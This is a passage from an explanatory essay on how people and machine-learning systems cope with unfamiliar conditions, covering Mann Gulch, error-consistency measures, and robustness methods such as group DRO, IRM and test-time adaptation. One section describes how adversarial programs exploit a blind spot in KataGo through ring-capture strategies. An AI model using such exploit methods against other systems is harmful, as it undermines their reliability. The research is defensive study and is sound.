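Firefighters sometimes get only one attempt, unlike players of these games, who can restart a level. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), the organisational theorist Karl Weick analysed a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, that killed 13 men on 5 August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed there that afternoon and met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone. Their radio smashed on the ground because its parachute failed to open.

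At about 5:40 p.m. the foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading the men towards the river when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was coming towards them, 200 yards ahead. He turned them round and led them up a steep slope through tall grass. The flames were soon 30 feet high and moving at about 7 miles an hour. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. He then set fire to the grass ahead and told them to lie down on the burnt ground, where the main fire would have little fuel.

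None of the men joined Dodge, who lay in the ashes and survived. They ran for the ridge, and two of them, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped unburned through a gap in the rocks. The official inquiry concluded that the others would have lived if they had joined Dodge.

Nobody knows how Dodge thought of the escape fire. James Fenimore Cooper had described one in an 1827 novel, but there is no evidence that Dodge knew of it. Most of his experience was in forests, where the method would not have worked. Weick suggests that Dodge recombined things he already knew. Fire needs fuel, so burning the grass in advance would leave none for the main fire. The Forest Service also had four guidelines for such emergencies: start a backfire, get to a ridge where fuel is thinner, turn into the fire and work through it, and choose the place where the fire will reach you. Weick argues that the escape fire fits all four,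 though he admits this stretches them a little.

The others had no comparable way to make sense of Dodge's order to lie down in a fire. They had expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning, and Weick argues that they explained away signs to the contrary until it was too late. In Klein's terms, they had recognised the wrong type of fire. The crew had also lost much of its organisation. Dodge had been away for part of the afternoon, the men hardly knew him, and they had talked little. When he told them to drop their tools, shortly before telling them to lie down, he took away equipment that was part of their identity as firefighters.

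Weick adds an explanation based on stress, citing research from 1959 which found that people under pressure fall back on their most practised responses. Running from a fire is far more practised than lying down in its path, so on this view Dodge's invention is harder to explain than the others' flight.

Weick's account is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of distrust from that of habit or lack of time. A fire moving at 610 feet a minute covers 200 yards in about a minute, which leaves little time for explanation. Weick drew on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Maclean interviewed the two remaining survivors almost three decades after the fire, and physical evidence at the site showed that their memories were less accurate for events before they reached safety than for events afterwards. He could not ask the men who died why they ran or whether they had understood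 the order.

A later disaster suggests that constant action can also be a problem. In 2013, a fire in Arizona killed 19 firefighters. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) argues that the fire's repeated changes drew people into one response after another, which interfered with their efforts to understand it.

People can also fixate on a familiar idea even when they face no danger or time pressure. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. In the tool game, many people tried to tip a container by dropping something on it, as they might in daily life, although putting a tool underneath was easier. Allen and colleagues' program had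 no such habit and usually found the easier solution sooner.

### Why the ability is hard to copy

A person who improvises has to predict what an action will do without examples of its use. On flight 232, the crew had to know how thrust affects an aircraft's heading and roll as well as its speed. Engineers can supply this kind of knowledge, called a *causal model*, for a game because they wrote its rules. They had no ready-made model of the damaged DC-10, and the NTSB built its simulation only after the crash. Like a shortcut, a causal model can also be wrong in a way that matters only in the new situation.

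The crew also changed their goals as the situation developed. At first the captain thought they might not reach a runway. Later, controllers planned for the aircraft to land on a runway almost 9,000 feet long, but it was lined up with a closed one of 6,600 feet. Left turns were difficult, so the captain accepted the shorter runway. When the controller mentioned keeping the aircraft clear of the city, the captain replied, "whatever you do, keep us away from the city". He had to weigh the passengers' chances against the danger to people on the ground, and no checklist had ranked these aims for him. A system that learned to maximise a single score can weigh the two only if that score reflects the value of both.

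People can improvise by trial and error only if they can survive a failed attempt. The captain could reduce the left engine's thrust, see what happened and change it again, and at 37,000 feet he had some room for error. Players of the tool game could reset the scene. Dodge could not test his escape fire on a small scale first, and the other men would have had to risk their lives on his prediction. Machines can safely make millions of attempts in simulation, but those attempts help only as far as the simulation matches the real situation.

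Some useful knowledge comes from practice with the body or with particular equipment. The instructor on flight 232 knew from earlier approaches without flaps that he would have to control the descent with engine power. When Dubey and colleagues reversed a game's arrow keys but left the picture unchanged, players took almost 3 minutes instead of 1.8. Such skills can be hard to put into words, so written descriptions may leave much of them out.

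Other people can supply knowledge, practical help and a second judgement. Flight 232's captain accepted the instructor's offer immediately, and the NTSB took the crew's cooperation as a sign that the airline's teamwork training was valuable. Less open crews can lose useful information. Weick reports research on two air disasters in which junior crew tended to hedge warnings or phrase them as questions, and captains were less likely to act on such warnings. A machine that improvises alongside people faces a similar difficulty, because even if its plan is right, they have to understand it or have good reason to trust it. The men at Mann Gulch did not understand their foreman's plan and had no good reason to trust it.

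### Are people trained too?

Much of the evidence supports the objection that people don't really go beyond their training, because evolution and a lifetime of experience have trained them too. Studies that Dubey and colleagues cite found that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months, group similar things at three to five months, and learn to recognise individual objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. The knowledge infants acquire earliest also mattered most in the game. The four men in flight 232's cockpit had about 88,000 hours of flying experience between them, and Dodge had been with the Forest Service longer than anyone else in his crew.

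The objection shows that some common comparisons are misleading. It is unfair to compare a person who solved a puzzle in five attempts with a network that failed after 4,500 practice levels, unless one also counts the person's years of handling objects. The objection also explains why people do so badly when nothing they know seems to apply. In the hardest version of the climbing game, many players said they could finish only by memorising it. The researchers then made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and struggled with it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

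But people who depend on experience can still do something new. None of the pilots had trained to steer a DC-10 by thrust alone, and Dodge knew of no earlier escape fire to copy. They combined parts of what they knew in a way that was new to them. Learned systems can do this too, as when language models work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. People and machines are therefore best compared by how much relevant experience they have, how far the new situation departs from it, and how many risky attempts they need to succeed.

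Successful improvisations can also become part of other people's training. Weick reports that Forest Service firefighters learned to use escape fires after Mann Gulch. The DC-10's manufacturer sent airlines the lessons from the flight 232 simulator trials, even though the NTSB found that pilots could not practise such a landing to any useful standard.

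## How machine errors differ from human errors

A person and a machine can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose a sentry and the road camera's software each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The sentry's mistakes might all be distant vehicles, while the software's might all be trucks on an unusual surface, a result of shortcut learning. Their equal scores would not reveal that only the software has trouble with a column of trucks crossing wet sand.

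### Measuring whether errors coincide

In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure called *error consistency* in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the satellite study with the same short title). Two observers agree on a picture if both label it correctly or both get it wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

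κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 80 percent of pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, they are expected to both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent and both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, for a total agreement of 68 percent. If they actually agree on 84 percent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 12 of every 100 pictures, instead of the 4 expected by chance.

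A κ of 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that they share no more mistakes than chance predicts. If two observers were each right 80 percent of the time and never failed on the same picture, they would agree on 60 percent of pictures and κ would be −0.25. The correction for chance matters because accurate observers agree on most pictures whatever their methods. Two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time agree on 90.5 percent of pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated.

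Geirhos and his colleagues applied the measure to the pictures in which outline and texture conflict, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. Average κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. It was also low, at 0.066, between people and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual pathway, whose mistakes closely matched ResNet-50's (0.711). These pictures were a severe test because people and networks weigh outline and texture differently. On black silhouettes, though, more accurate networks made more human-like errors.

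*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that κ does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and a network calls it an oven, this counts as agreement. A second measure, *misclassification agreement*, is how often two observers chose the same wrong label for the pictures they both got wrong, again corrected for chance.

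### What "out-of-distribution" means for people

Whether a picture is out-of-distribution depends on a network's training data. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that the term therefore has no direct meaning for people. A person has a lifetime of varied, unrecorded experience instead of a finite, controlled training set. Researchers can't check how many foggy mornings a volunteer has seen the way they can check how many foggy pictures a network trained on.

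Xu and colleagues therefore rank distorted pictures by how hard people find them. They used existing data in which people sorted pictures into 16 classes, such as car, dog and chair. For each type and strength of distortion, they converted people's accuracy, a, into log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), because raw scores bunch up just below 100 percent. The score for a distortion is

(average log-odds on distorted pictures − average on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures

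On clear pictures, people's average log-odds of being correct were 2.14, or about 89 percent correct, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduced people's accuracy to 50 percent, where the log-odds are 0, would score (0 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −7.6.

The scale makes very different distortions comparable. For example, one level of blurring looks nothing like one level of a filter that leaves only fine detail, but people found them about equally hard. A statistical fit divided the conditions into four groups: reference (about as easy as clear pictures), near, far and extreme. People did no better than guessing in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison of people with models.

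This scale measures difficulty, not unfamiliarity. In 7 of the 65 distorted conditions, including sketches and photographs turned on their side, people did not do reliably worse than on clear pictures, although with only four people in each condition, the test could have missed a small effect. People rarely see a bicycle turned through 90 degrees, but they can still recognise it. Conversely, thick fog is hard to see through even for someone who drives in it every week. The scale is useful for comparing errors at equal difficulty, but it can't show whether a person or a model copes better with unfamiliar things.

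### How human-like the errors of vision models are

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people on these pictures. The models were usually more accurate on clear or nearly clear ones. To judge how human-like each model's errors were, the team averaged its κ and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average between people. A ratio of 1 means a model's errors match people's as well as another person's do.

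No model came close to 1. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and captions together, made the most consistently human-like errors. Older convolutional networks, which build up a description from small patches of the picture, made more human-like errors than vision transformers in the near group but less human-like ones in the far group. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite order, but its abstract and detailed results give this one.) Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and outline usually point to the same answer when a picture is fairly clear, so a network that relies on texture can make the same mistakes as people. Severe distortion can destroy the texture, and the network's errors then stop resembling people's.

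People also agree less with each other as pictures get harder. In the near group, several people often mistake a distorted picture for the same object. In the far group, errors vary more from person to person. When contrast was very low, people failed to recognise largely the same pictures but guessed different objects. A low κ between a model and people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other on the same pictures.

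The models in that study were mostly several years old, and some newer ones have reached the human level of κ on one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had labelled in an earlier study. The κ between pairs of people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four reached the human average, with κ of 0.54 to 0.59. The person closest to the rest of the group scored 0.616, so these four models agreed with people about as much as the most typical person did.

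That is a real but narrow exception to the finding of Xu and colleagues. The silhouettes and the people's answers have been public for years, so they could have entered the models' training data. Athreya and Malladi also asked models to pick the odd one out among colours and among objects, and to count the colours in a chart. The models' rankings for human-likeness on the four tasks were only weakly related. On the six unusual distortions of LAION-C, where the best models beat people overall, Li and colleagues found values of κ between 0.15 and 0.45.

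### Which class gets mistaken for which

Confusion between two classes can be lopsided, as when an observer calls 10 percent of dogs cats but only 4 percent of cats dogs, a difference of 6 percentage points. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measured such differences for all 120 pairs of 16 classes, using about 83,000 human answers to pictures with 12 kinds of distortion. It compared people with three standard networks and with versions of ResNet-50 trained on distorted pictures.

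| Group | Pairs with lopsided confusion | Average difference in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2% | 4.2 points |
| All networks | 53.5% | 14.1 points |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 50.3% | 3.0 points |
| Networks trained on mixed noise | 58.3% | 2.5 points |

People showed many small biases, while networks showed fewer but stronger ones. The three standard networks were more biased overall than people, though their accuracy did not differ significantly. In the standard networks, about 45 percent of pairs were biased. Training on one distortion or on mixed noise raised that share somewhat, but it stayed far below the share in people. This training also made the biases weaker than people's.

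The difference in strength is better evidence than the difference in spread, because any imbalance made a pair count as lopsided, so the first column depends partly on how many answers the researchers had. In a second analysis, which pooled answers over all strengths of each distortion, the human figure was 92.3 percent. In that analysis, fifteen newer models still showed fewer and stronger biases than people, even those whose κ with people was among the highest.

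The networks' most common wrong answer also varied more from one distortion to another than people's did. On a scale where 1 means the most common wrong answer was always the same, people scored 0.73 and the networks scored between 0.21 and 0.46. A network that tends to call blurred objects "dog" therefore may not do the same with noisy ones.

### Copies that fail together

A hundred human sentries are somewhat different observers, whereas a hundred copies of a program all give the same picture the same label, unless the software adds randomness. Without that randomness, κ between any two copies is 1.

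Suppose five observers vote on each picture and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only about 0.9 percent of pictures. Five copies of one program are all wrong on the same 10 percent, so the extra four don't make the vote more accurate. Five people would fall in between, because their errors are related but not identical.

Copies of the same software in different places receive different pictures, which usually spreads their errors out. But when the same new condition reaches all of them, such as the first snow of winter or a new paint scheme on enemy vehicles, a fault that had caused occasional mistakes can affect every copy on the same morning. Shared software also has an advantage, because a single repair can reach every copy, whereas people have to learn one by one.

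Buying a second model may help less than expected. The highest κ that Geirhos and his colleagues found was 0.793, between two networks trained on ImageNet that had different designs and very different numbers of layers. Combining models helps most when their errors are independent, so pairing these two would help little. Separate training does produce some variety, as the disagreements among the fifty ResNets showed.

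People can fail together too, especially if they share an assumption, as the players who all ran straight to the princess did.

### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

Errors that a person would never make are hard to anticipate, and the board game Go is a well-studied example. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations.

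Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and, when planning ahead, used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

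The team then trained a new adversary against the version with that rule. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, more than enough for superhuman play. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

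The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which is normally decisive.

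Anyone who judged KataGo as a human player would not expect this, because people who can beat professionals also know how to protect a large group. An older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that it often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

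*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its practice games from positions with dangerous rings. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

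| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (network of December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (network of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and the rules against repeating a position then kept KataGo from recapturing. The adversaries in the other rows used new versions of the ring. To a human player, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to deal with.

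Each defence stopped or greatly weakened the attacks it had trained against, and new attacks took more computing power. One adversary beat the defender from the nine rounds in 81 percent of games at 512 search steps but in only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions of KataGo would resist attacks.

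Changing the network's design did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training a program against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, so the program has little chance to learn about it. The weakness also extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the original ring adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an ordinary player of its strength would have almost no chance of winning a game against either.

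### When different errors are useful

If a person and a machine are each right on 80 of 100 pictures but fail on different ones, each could correct the other's errors.

| κ between them | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 16 | 12 |
| 0 | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| −0.25 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right on 88, 96 or 100 pictures. The less their errors overlap, the more the pair can gain. But someone who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would be right on 80 on average in all three cases, the same as either of them alone. Different errors help only if the person has some way to tell who is right, such as a closer look, another sensor or a confidence score that is reliable in those conditions.

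It is harder for a person and a machine to do better together than alone when one is much more accurate than the other. Suppose the machine labels 95 percent of pictures correctly, the person labels 70 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 32 percent of pictures, and the machine is right in 89 percent of those disagreements. The person has to settle more than 89 percent of them correctly to improve on the machine alone. A Go player who sees that the program KataGo's ring of stones is being surrounded would be right to overrule it, even when it estimates a 99 percent chance of winning, but would play much worse by overruling it whenever a move looked odd.

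The person also needs time to intervene and must form a judgement independently of the machine's answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can prevent this independent judgement even when a person is present. Unfamiliar conditions may also make both the person and the machine less accurate. If each is right on only half the pictures and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on a quarter of them.

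Xu and colleagues see human-like errors as an advantage because people can predict them more easily. Predictability matters most when a machine works alone among people, such as a driverless car whose mistakes pedestrians have to anticipate. But a radiologist who studies a scan before looking at the software's answer may gain more from software whose mistakes differ from their own.

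## Methods for coping with new conditions

People can catch some of a machine's errors by checking its answers, but engineers also try to make the machine itself cope better. Some methods, used during training, aim to keep performance steady when conditions change. Others let the system adapt during use so that it can recover. Few of these methods alert users that conditions have changed.

### Broader training

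An obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of conditions, so that fewer are unfamiliar. If engineers add enough foggy pictures to the road camera's training set, fog is no longer out-of-distribution. Pretraining on web pictures widens the range on a huge scale, and also gives a network features that engineers can reuse when they have few examples of their own task.

Engineers can use a simulator to train robots in varied conditions. In *domain randomisation*, the software picks new colours, lighting, camera positions, weights and friction for each simulated run. A policy that succeeds in all the runs can't depend on one table colour or camera angle. A real kitchen may fall within the range it was trained on, even if no simulated kitchen looked quite like it.

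Engineers who train a system on varied conditions have to guess what will vary. In the robot tests by Cui and colleagues, extra training on varied pictures helped with a moved camera but not with rotated coordinate axes. Too much variety can also reduce performance. A robot that must walk on both ice and carpet may learn a slow gait that is safe on both, unless it can detect the floor type from its first steps.

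### Protecting the worst-off group

A model trained to minimize average loss can fail on small groups of examples. The road camera's pictures, in which the background predicts the label 95 percent of the time, fall into four groups: trucks on gravel, cars on pavement, trucks on pavement and cars on gravel. The background rule gets every picture right in the first two groups and wrong in the other two, which make up only 5 percent of the collection. Its average error is 5 percent, but its error in the worst group is 100 percent. The shape rule gets 15 percent of the pictures wrong in every group, so its average and worst-group errors are both 15 percent.

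*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) trains on the worst group instead of the average. It looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss of model θ on group g) ]

In the example, this method selects the shape rule. If a model's error rate is at most 15 percent in each group, it is also at most 15 percent in any mixture of those groups, because an average can't exceed its largest value. The error rate would therefore stay within that limit at a site where trucks and cars swap lanes. The limit doesn't apply to snow, because none of the groups includes it.

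Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tried this on large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For the first test, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the second test, a network classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few men were blond. In the third, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

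With the usual training settings, group DRO brought no gain on hair colour and almost none on sentences. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the loss in every group was already close to zero, leaving little to reduce. The method worked once the team stopped training early or strongly penalised large parameter values, so that the networks could no longer fit everything. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test data for ordinary training run to the end and for group DRO stopped early.

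| Task | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Sentences | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Accuracy on the worst groups rose by 12 to 47 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. But someone had to label the group of every training example, so the engineers already knew the shortcut. Conditions can also change within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the smallest group of birds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably. Group DRO's score rose, apparently because the original data mislabeled three species.

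### Seeking a rule that holds at every site

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't require engineers to name the shortcut. They only have to record which site, or "environment", each example came from. The method splits the network into a part φ that turns a picture into features and a part w that turns features into a label. It then solves

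minimise over φ and w: loss at site 1 + … + loss at site m,
provided that, at every site, no other w would do better with the same φ

The method can reject a shortcut only if the shortcut's reliability varies between the training sites. Suppose a gravel background indicates a truck 95 percent of the time at one site and 80 percent of the time at another. No single forecast from the background is best at both sites, so the method rejects the background. If shape is right 85 percent of the time at both sites, one forecast from shape is best at both, and the method accepts shape. But if gravel indicates a truck 95 percent of the time at both sites, the method accepts the background too.

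The condition is hard to check exactly because it requires finding the best w at every site for each φ considered. The practical version instead adds a penalty that grows when a small change to w would reduce the loss at some site. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that this penalty is a looser condition, which also allows rules that violate the original one, and that training favours those rules when their loss is lower. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version can fail even on very simple problems modelled on those that motivated IRM, and can then do worse at new sites than ordinary training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the method succeeds for linear models and concluded that it fails more often than it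 succeeds.

A newer method uses the order in which engineers collected the data instead of site labels. A robot's first demonstrations might use one table colour and later ones another. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, runs a shift detector over the network's features in that order during training. The detector's score rises if the features reveal the new colour. Training penalises a high score, so the network learns features that hide the colour. This can work only if the training data already contain a mild form of the change the network will face later.

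### How hard plain training is to beat

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for generalising to new domains, but had tested them on different data with different networks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare nine methods, including ordinary training, group DRO and IRM, on seven collections of pictures. One collection, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Each network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. After training 45,900 networks, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven collections.

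Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four collections. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7 percent against 84.5. Part of that margin came from a larger network than most earlier work had used, and from random crops and colour changes in the training pictures. These forms of broader training evidently helped at least as much as the specialised methods had.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also showed that comparisons between methods can easily mislead, depending on how researchers choose each method's settings. Engineers normally choose the settings that score best on held-back data. With no data from the new domain, they can hold back pictures from the old domains, which makes sense if the new domain is similar. They can also leave each old domain out of training in turn and test on it, which makes sense if the new domain differs from the old ones about as much as they differ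 from each other. Researchers who tune a method on the new domain itself are using information that an engineer would not have.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with focusing the field on rigorous evaluation. Since then, some methods have scored slightly higher than ordinary training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS scores of 83.8 percent for ordinary training, 81.1 for IRM and 86.4 for SAGM, a newer method, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) had the best scores on three collections when the pretrained part of the network stayed fixed. But when the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on the PACS photographs, their method scored 95.0 percent, ordinary training 95.1 and IRM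 95.2.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) attributes this to a conflict between the training loss and the penalty that most of these methods add to it. Reducing the penalty may make the network fit its training data worse and then do worse everywhere. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only where this doesn't raise the training loss above its minimum. This can help to choose between rules that fit equally well. Taken literally, though, it would keep the road camera's background rule, because that rule has the lower training error.

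### Adapting to unlabelled pictures

A system in use usually receives pictures without right answers. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts the network using those pictures alone, and a common version tries to make the predictions less uncertain. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the labels. Probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent give an entropy of 1.03, and 90, 5 and 5 percent give 0.39. The minimum is 0, when one label has 100 percent.

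The software usually changes only the network's *normalisation layers*. Each layer subtracts an average from each feature, divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies by one adjustable number and adds another. The average and standard deviation normally come from the training data. During adaptation, the software recomputes them from the current batch of pictures, then changes the two adjustable numbers in small steps that lower the average entropy.

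Suppose a feature that responds to sharp edges averages 10 in clear weather, with a standard deviation of 4, and a typical truck scores 14. The layer turns this into (14 − 10)/4 = 1. Fog cuts all the values to 40 percent, so the truck scores 5.6. With the old figures, the layer gives (5.6 − 10)/4 = −1.1, as if the truck had unusually weak edges. With the foggy batch's average of 4 and standard deviation of 1.6, it gives (5.6 − 4)/1.6 = 1 again. Lowering the entropy of the model's predictions can help further if most foggy trucks and cars already get the right label. This tends to move the dividing line away from places where many pictures lie, and often into the gap between trucks and cars.

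The same calculation goes wrong if a convoy of trucks fills the batch. The average is then 5.6, so a typical truck comes out as 0, and its sharp edges no longer distinguish it. Successive frames from one camera often make a one-sided batch like this. Very small batches cause a similar problem, because a few pictures give poor estimates of the average.

Minimising entropy can make a network less accurate. Labelling every picture "car" with 100 percent confidence gives an entropy of zero, the best possible score. If the network starts with a slight lean towards "car", each step can strengthen it until the network gives no other label, a failure called *collapse*. Engineers can reduce the risk by blending the batch's statistics with those from training, skipping the most uncertain pictures, or periodically restoring the original network, though restoring it also discards anything useful it has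 learned since.

Test-time adaptation can restore performance, but it doesn't detect changes, since it treats every batch the same way. It also raises the model's confidence whether or not the predicted labels are right, so it can keep a detector that relies on low confidence from triggering. It suits changes in how things look when the mix of labels stays fairly even. It can't correct for a concept shift, such as the pickups with hidden weapons.

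### Practice tasks and worked examples

*Test-time training* gives the network a second task whose answers the software can generate itself. For example, the software rotates a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the rotation. During ordinary training, the network learns this task alongside labelling vehicles, and both tasks share its early layers. When a foggy picture arrives, the software rotates it several ways and uses the known rotations to adjust the shared layers. The network then labels the vehicle.

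A network can be adapted to new conditions by training it on a practice task, such as recognising how a picture has been turned. This can work on a single picture, and the network can't get a perfect score by labelling everything "car". But it helps only if getting better at the practice task also makes the network better at labelling vehicles. A network that uses the position of the sky to tell how a picture has been turned may learn nothing that helps it recognise trucks in fog.

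A language model can adapt without any change to its parameters if someone puts worked examples in the prompt. An office that switches to a new form could show the model five completed copies and ask it to fill in a sixth. The examples have to be correct and relevant, and they affect the model's output only while they remain in the prompt. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model worked out a new rule or recognised an old one, which was also true of the bell curve that a language model continued correctly.

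### Agents that write a program of the world

Language models can also collect their own examples and turn them into a program. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a model, with its parameters fixed, writes and revises code that predicts what each action in a game will do. The harness runs this code against the record of every earlier move and reports where its predictions were wrong. Once the code fits the record, the model can use it to search for a plan without making moves in the real game. The harness then carries out the plan one move at a time and drops the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

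In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The check showed that the program's predictions matched 138 of 139 recorded moves. The model added a rule for the tile that had changed the key's colour, and the predictions then matched all 139.

Zeng and colleagues tested the harness on the 25 public games. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 percent in Schema, up from 58.7 percent in Anthropic's own coding harness, which also lets the model keep notes and run code. Fable 5 finished all the games with 57 percent as many actions as the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 45.4 to 86.1 percent. To see which parts of Schema mattered, the team removed them one at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games.

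| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No check against earlier moves | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4 |

The last row shows how much it helps to notice a change. In one game, each refuelling station works only once. Without the check, the model treated the stations as reusable, continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

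These models' training data ended before ARC-AGI-3 came out, so they are unlikely to have memorised the games. However, the researchers could study the public games while they built the harness, Schema, and Lehmann and Vahdati found that improvements made that way often don't carry over. But Schema also helped in two other tests. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of DiG-bench's 21 public games with Schema, compared with 11 in a basic harness. The advantage was smaller at maximum effort, where Astra won all 21 games with Schema and 19 without. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, the model worked out how sliding on ice works after about 2,600 moves and used the rule in a different room some 25,000 moves later.

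Schema both detects changes and adapts to them, but it depends on a world regular enough for a program to predict. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning system for underwater vehicles that worked in a simulator, where every unexpected reading meant that something had changed. In the sea, however, noisy readings would keep failing to match its model, and constant replanning could leave the vehicle motionless or drifting. Its developers had to group similar readings before it could operate in open water.

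### Forgetting, and tests that no longer apply

Training on new examples can destroy what a network learned from old ones, because it stores both in the same parameters. If engineers train the road camera's network for a week on foggy pictures alone, the loss doesn't count its mistakes in sunshine. To limit the forgetting, they can mix old pictures into the new training, penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most before, or keep a separate small set of adjustments for each condition. The last method works only if a person or program can identify the current condition.

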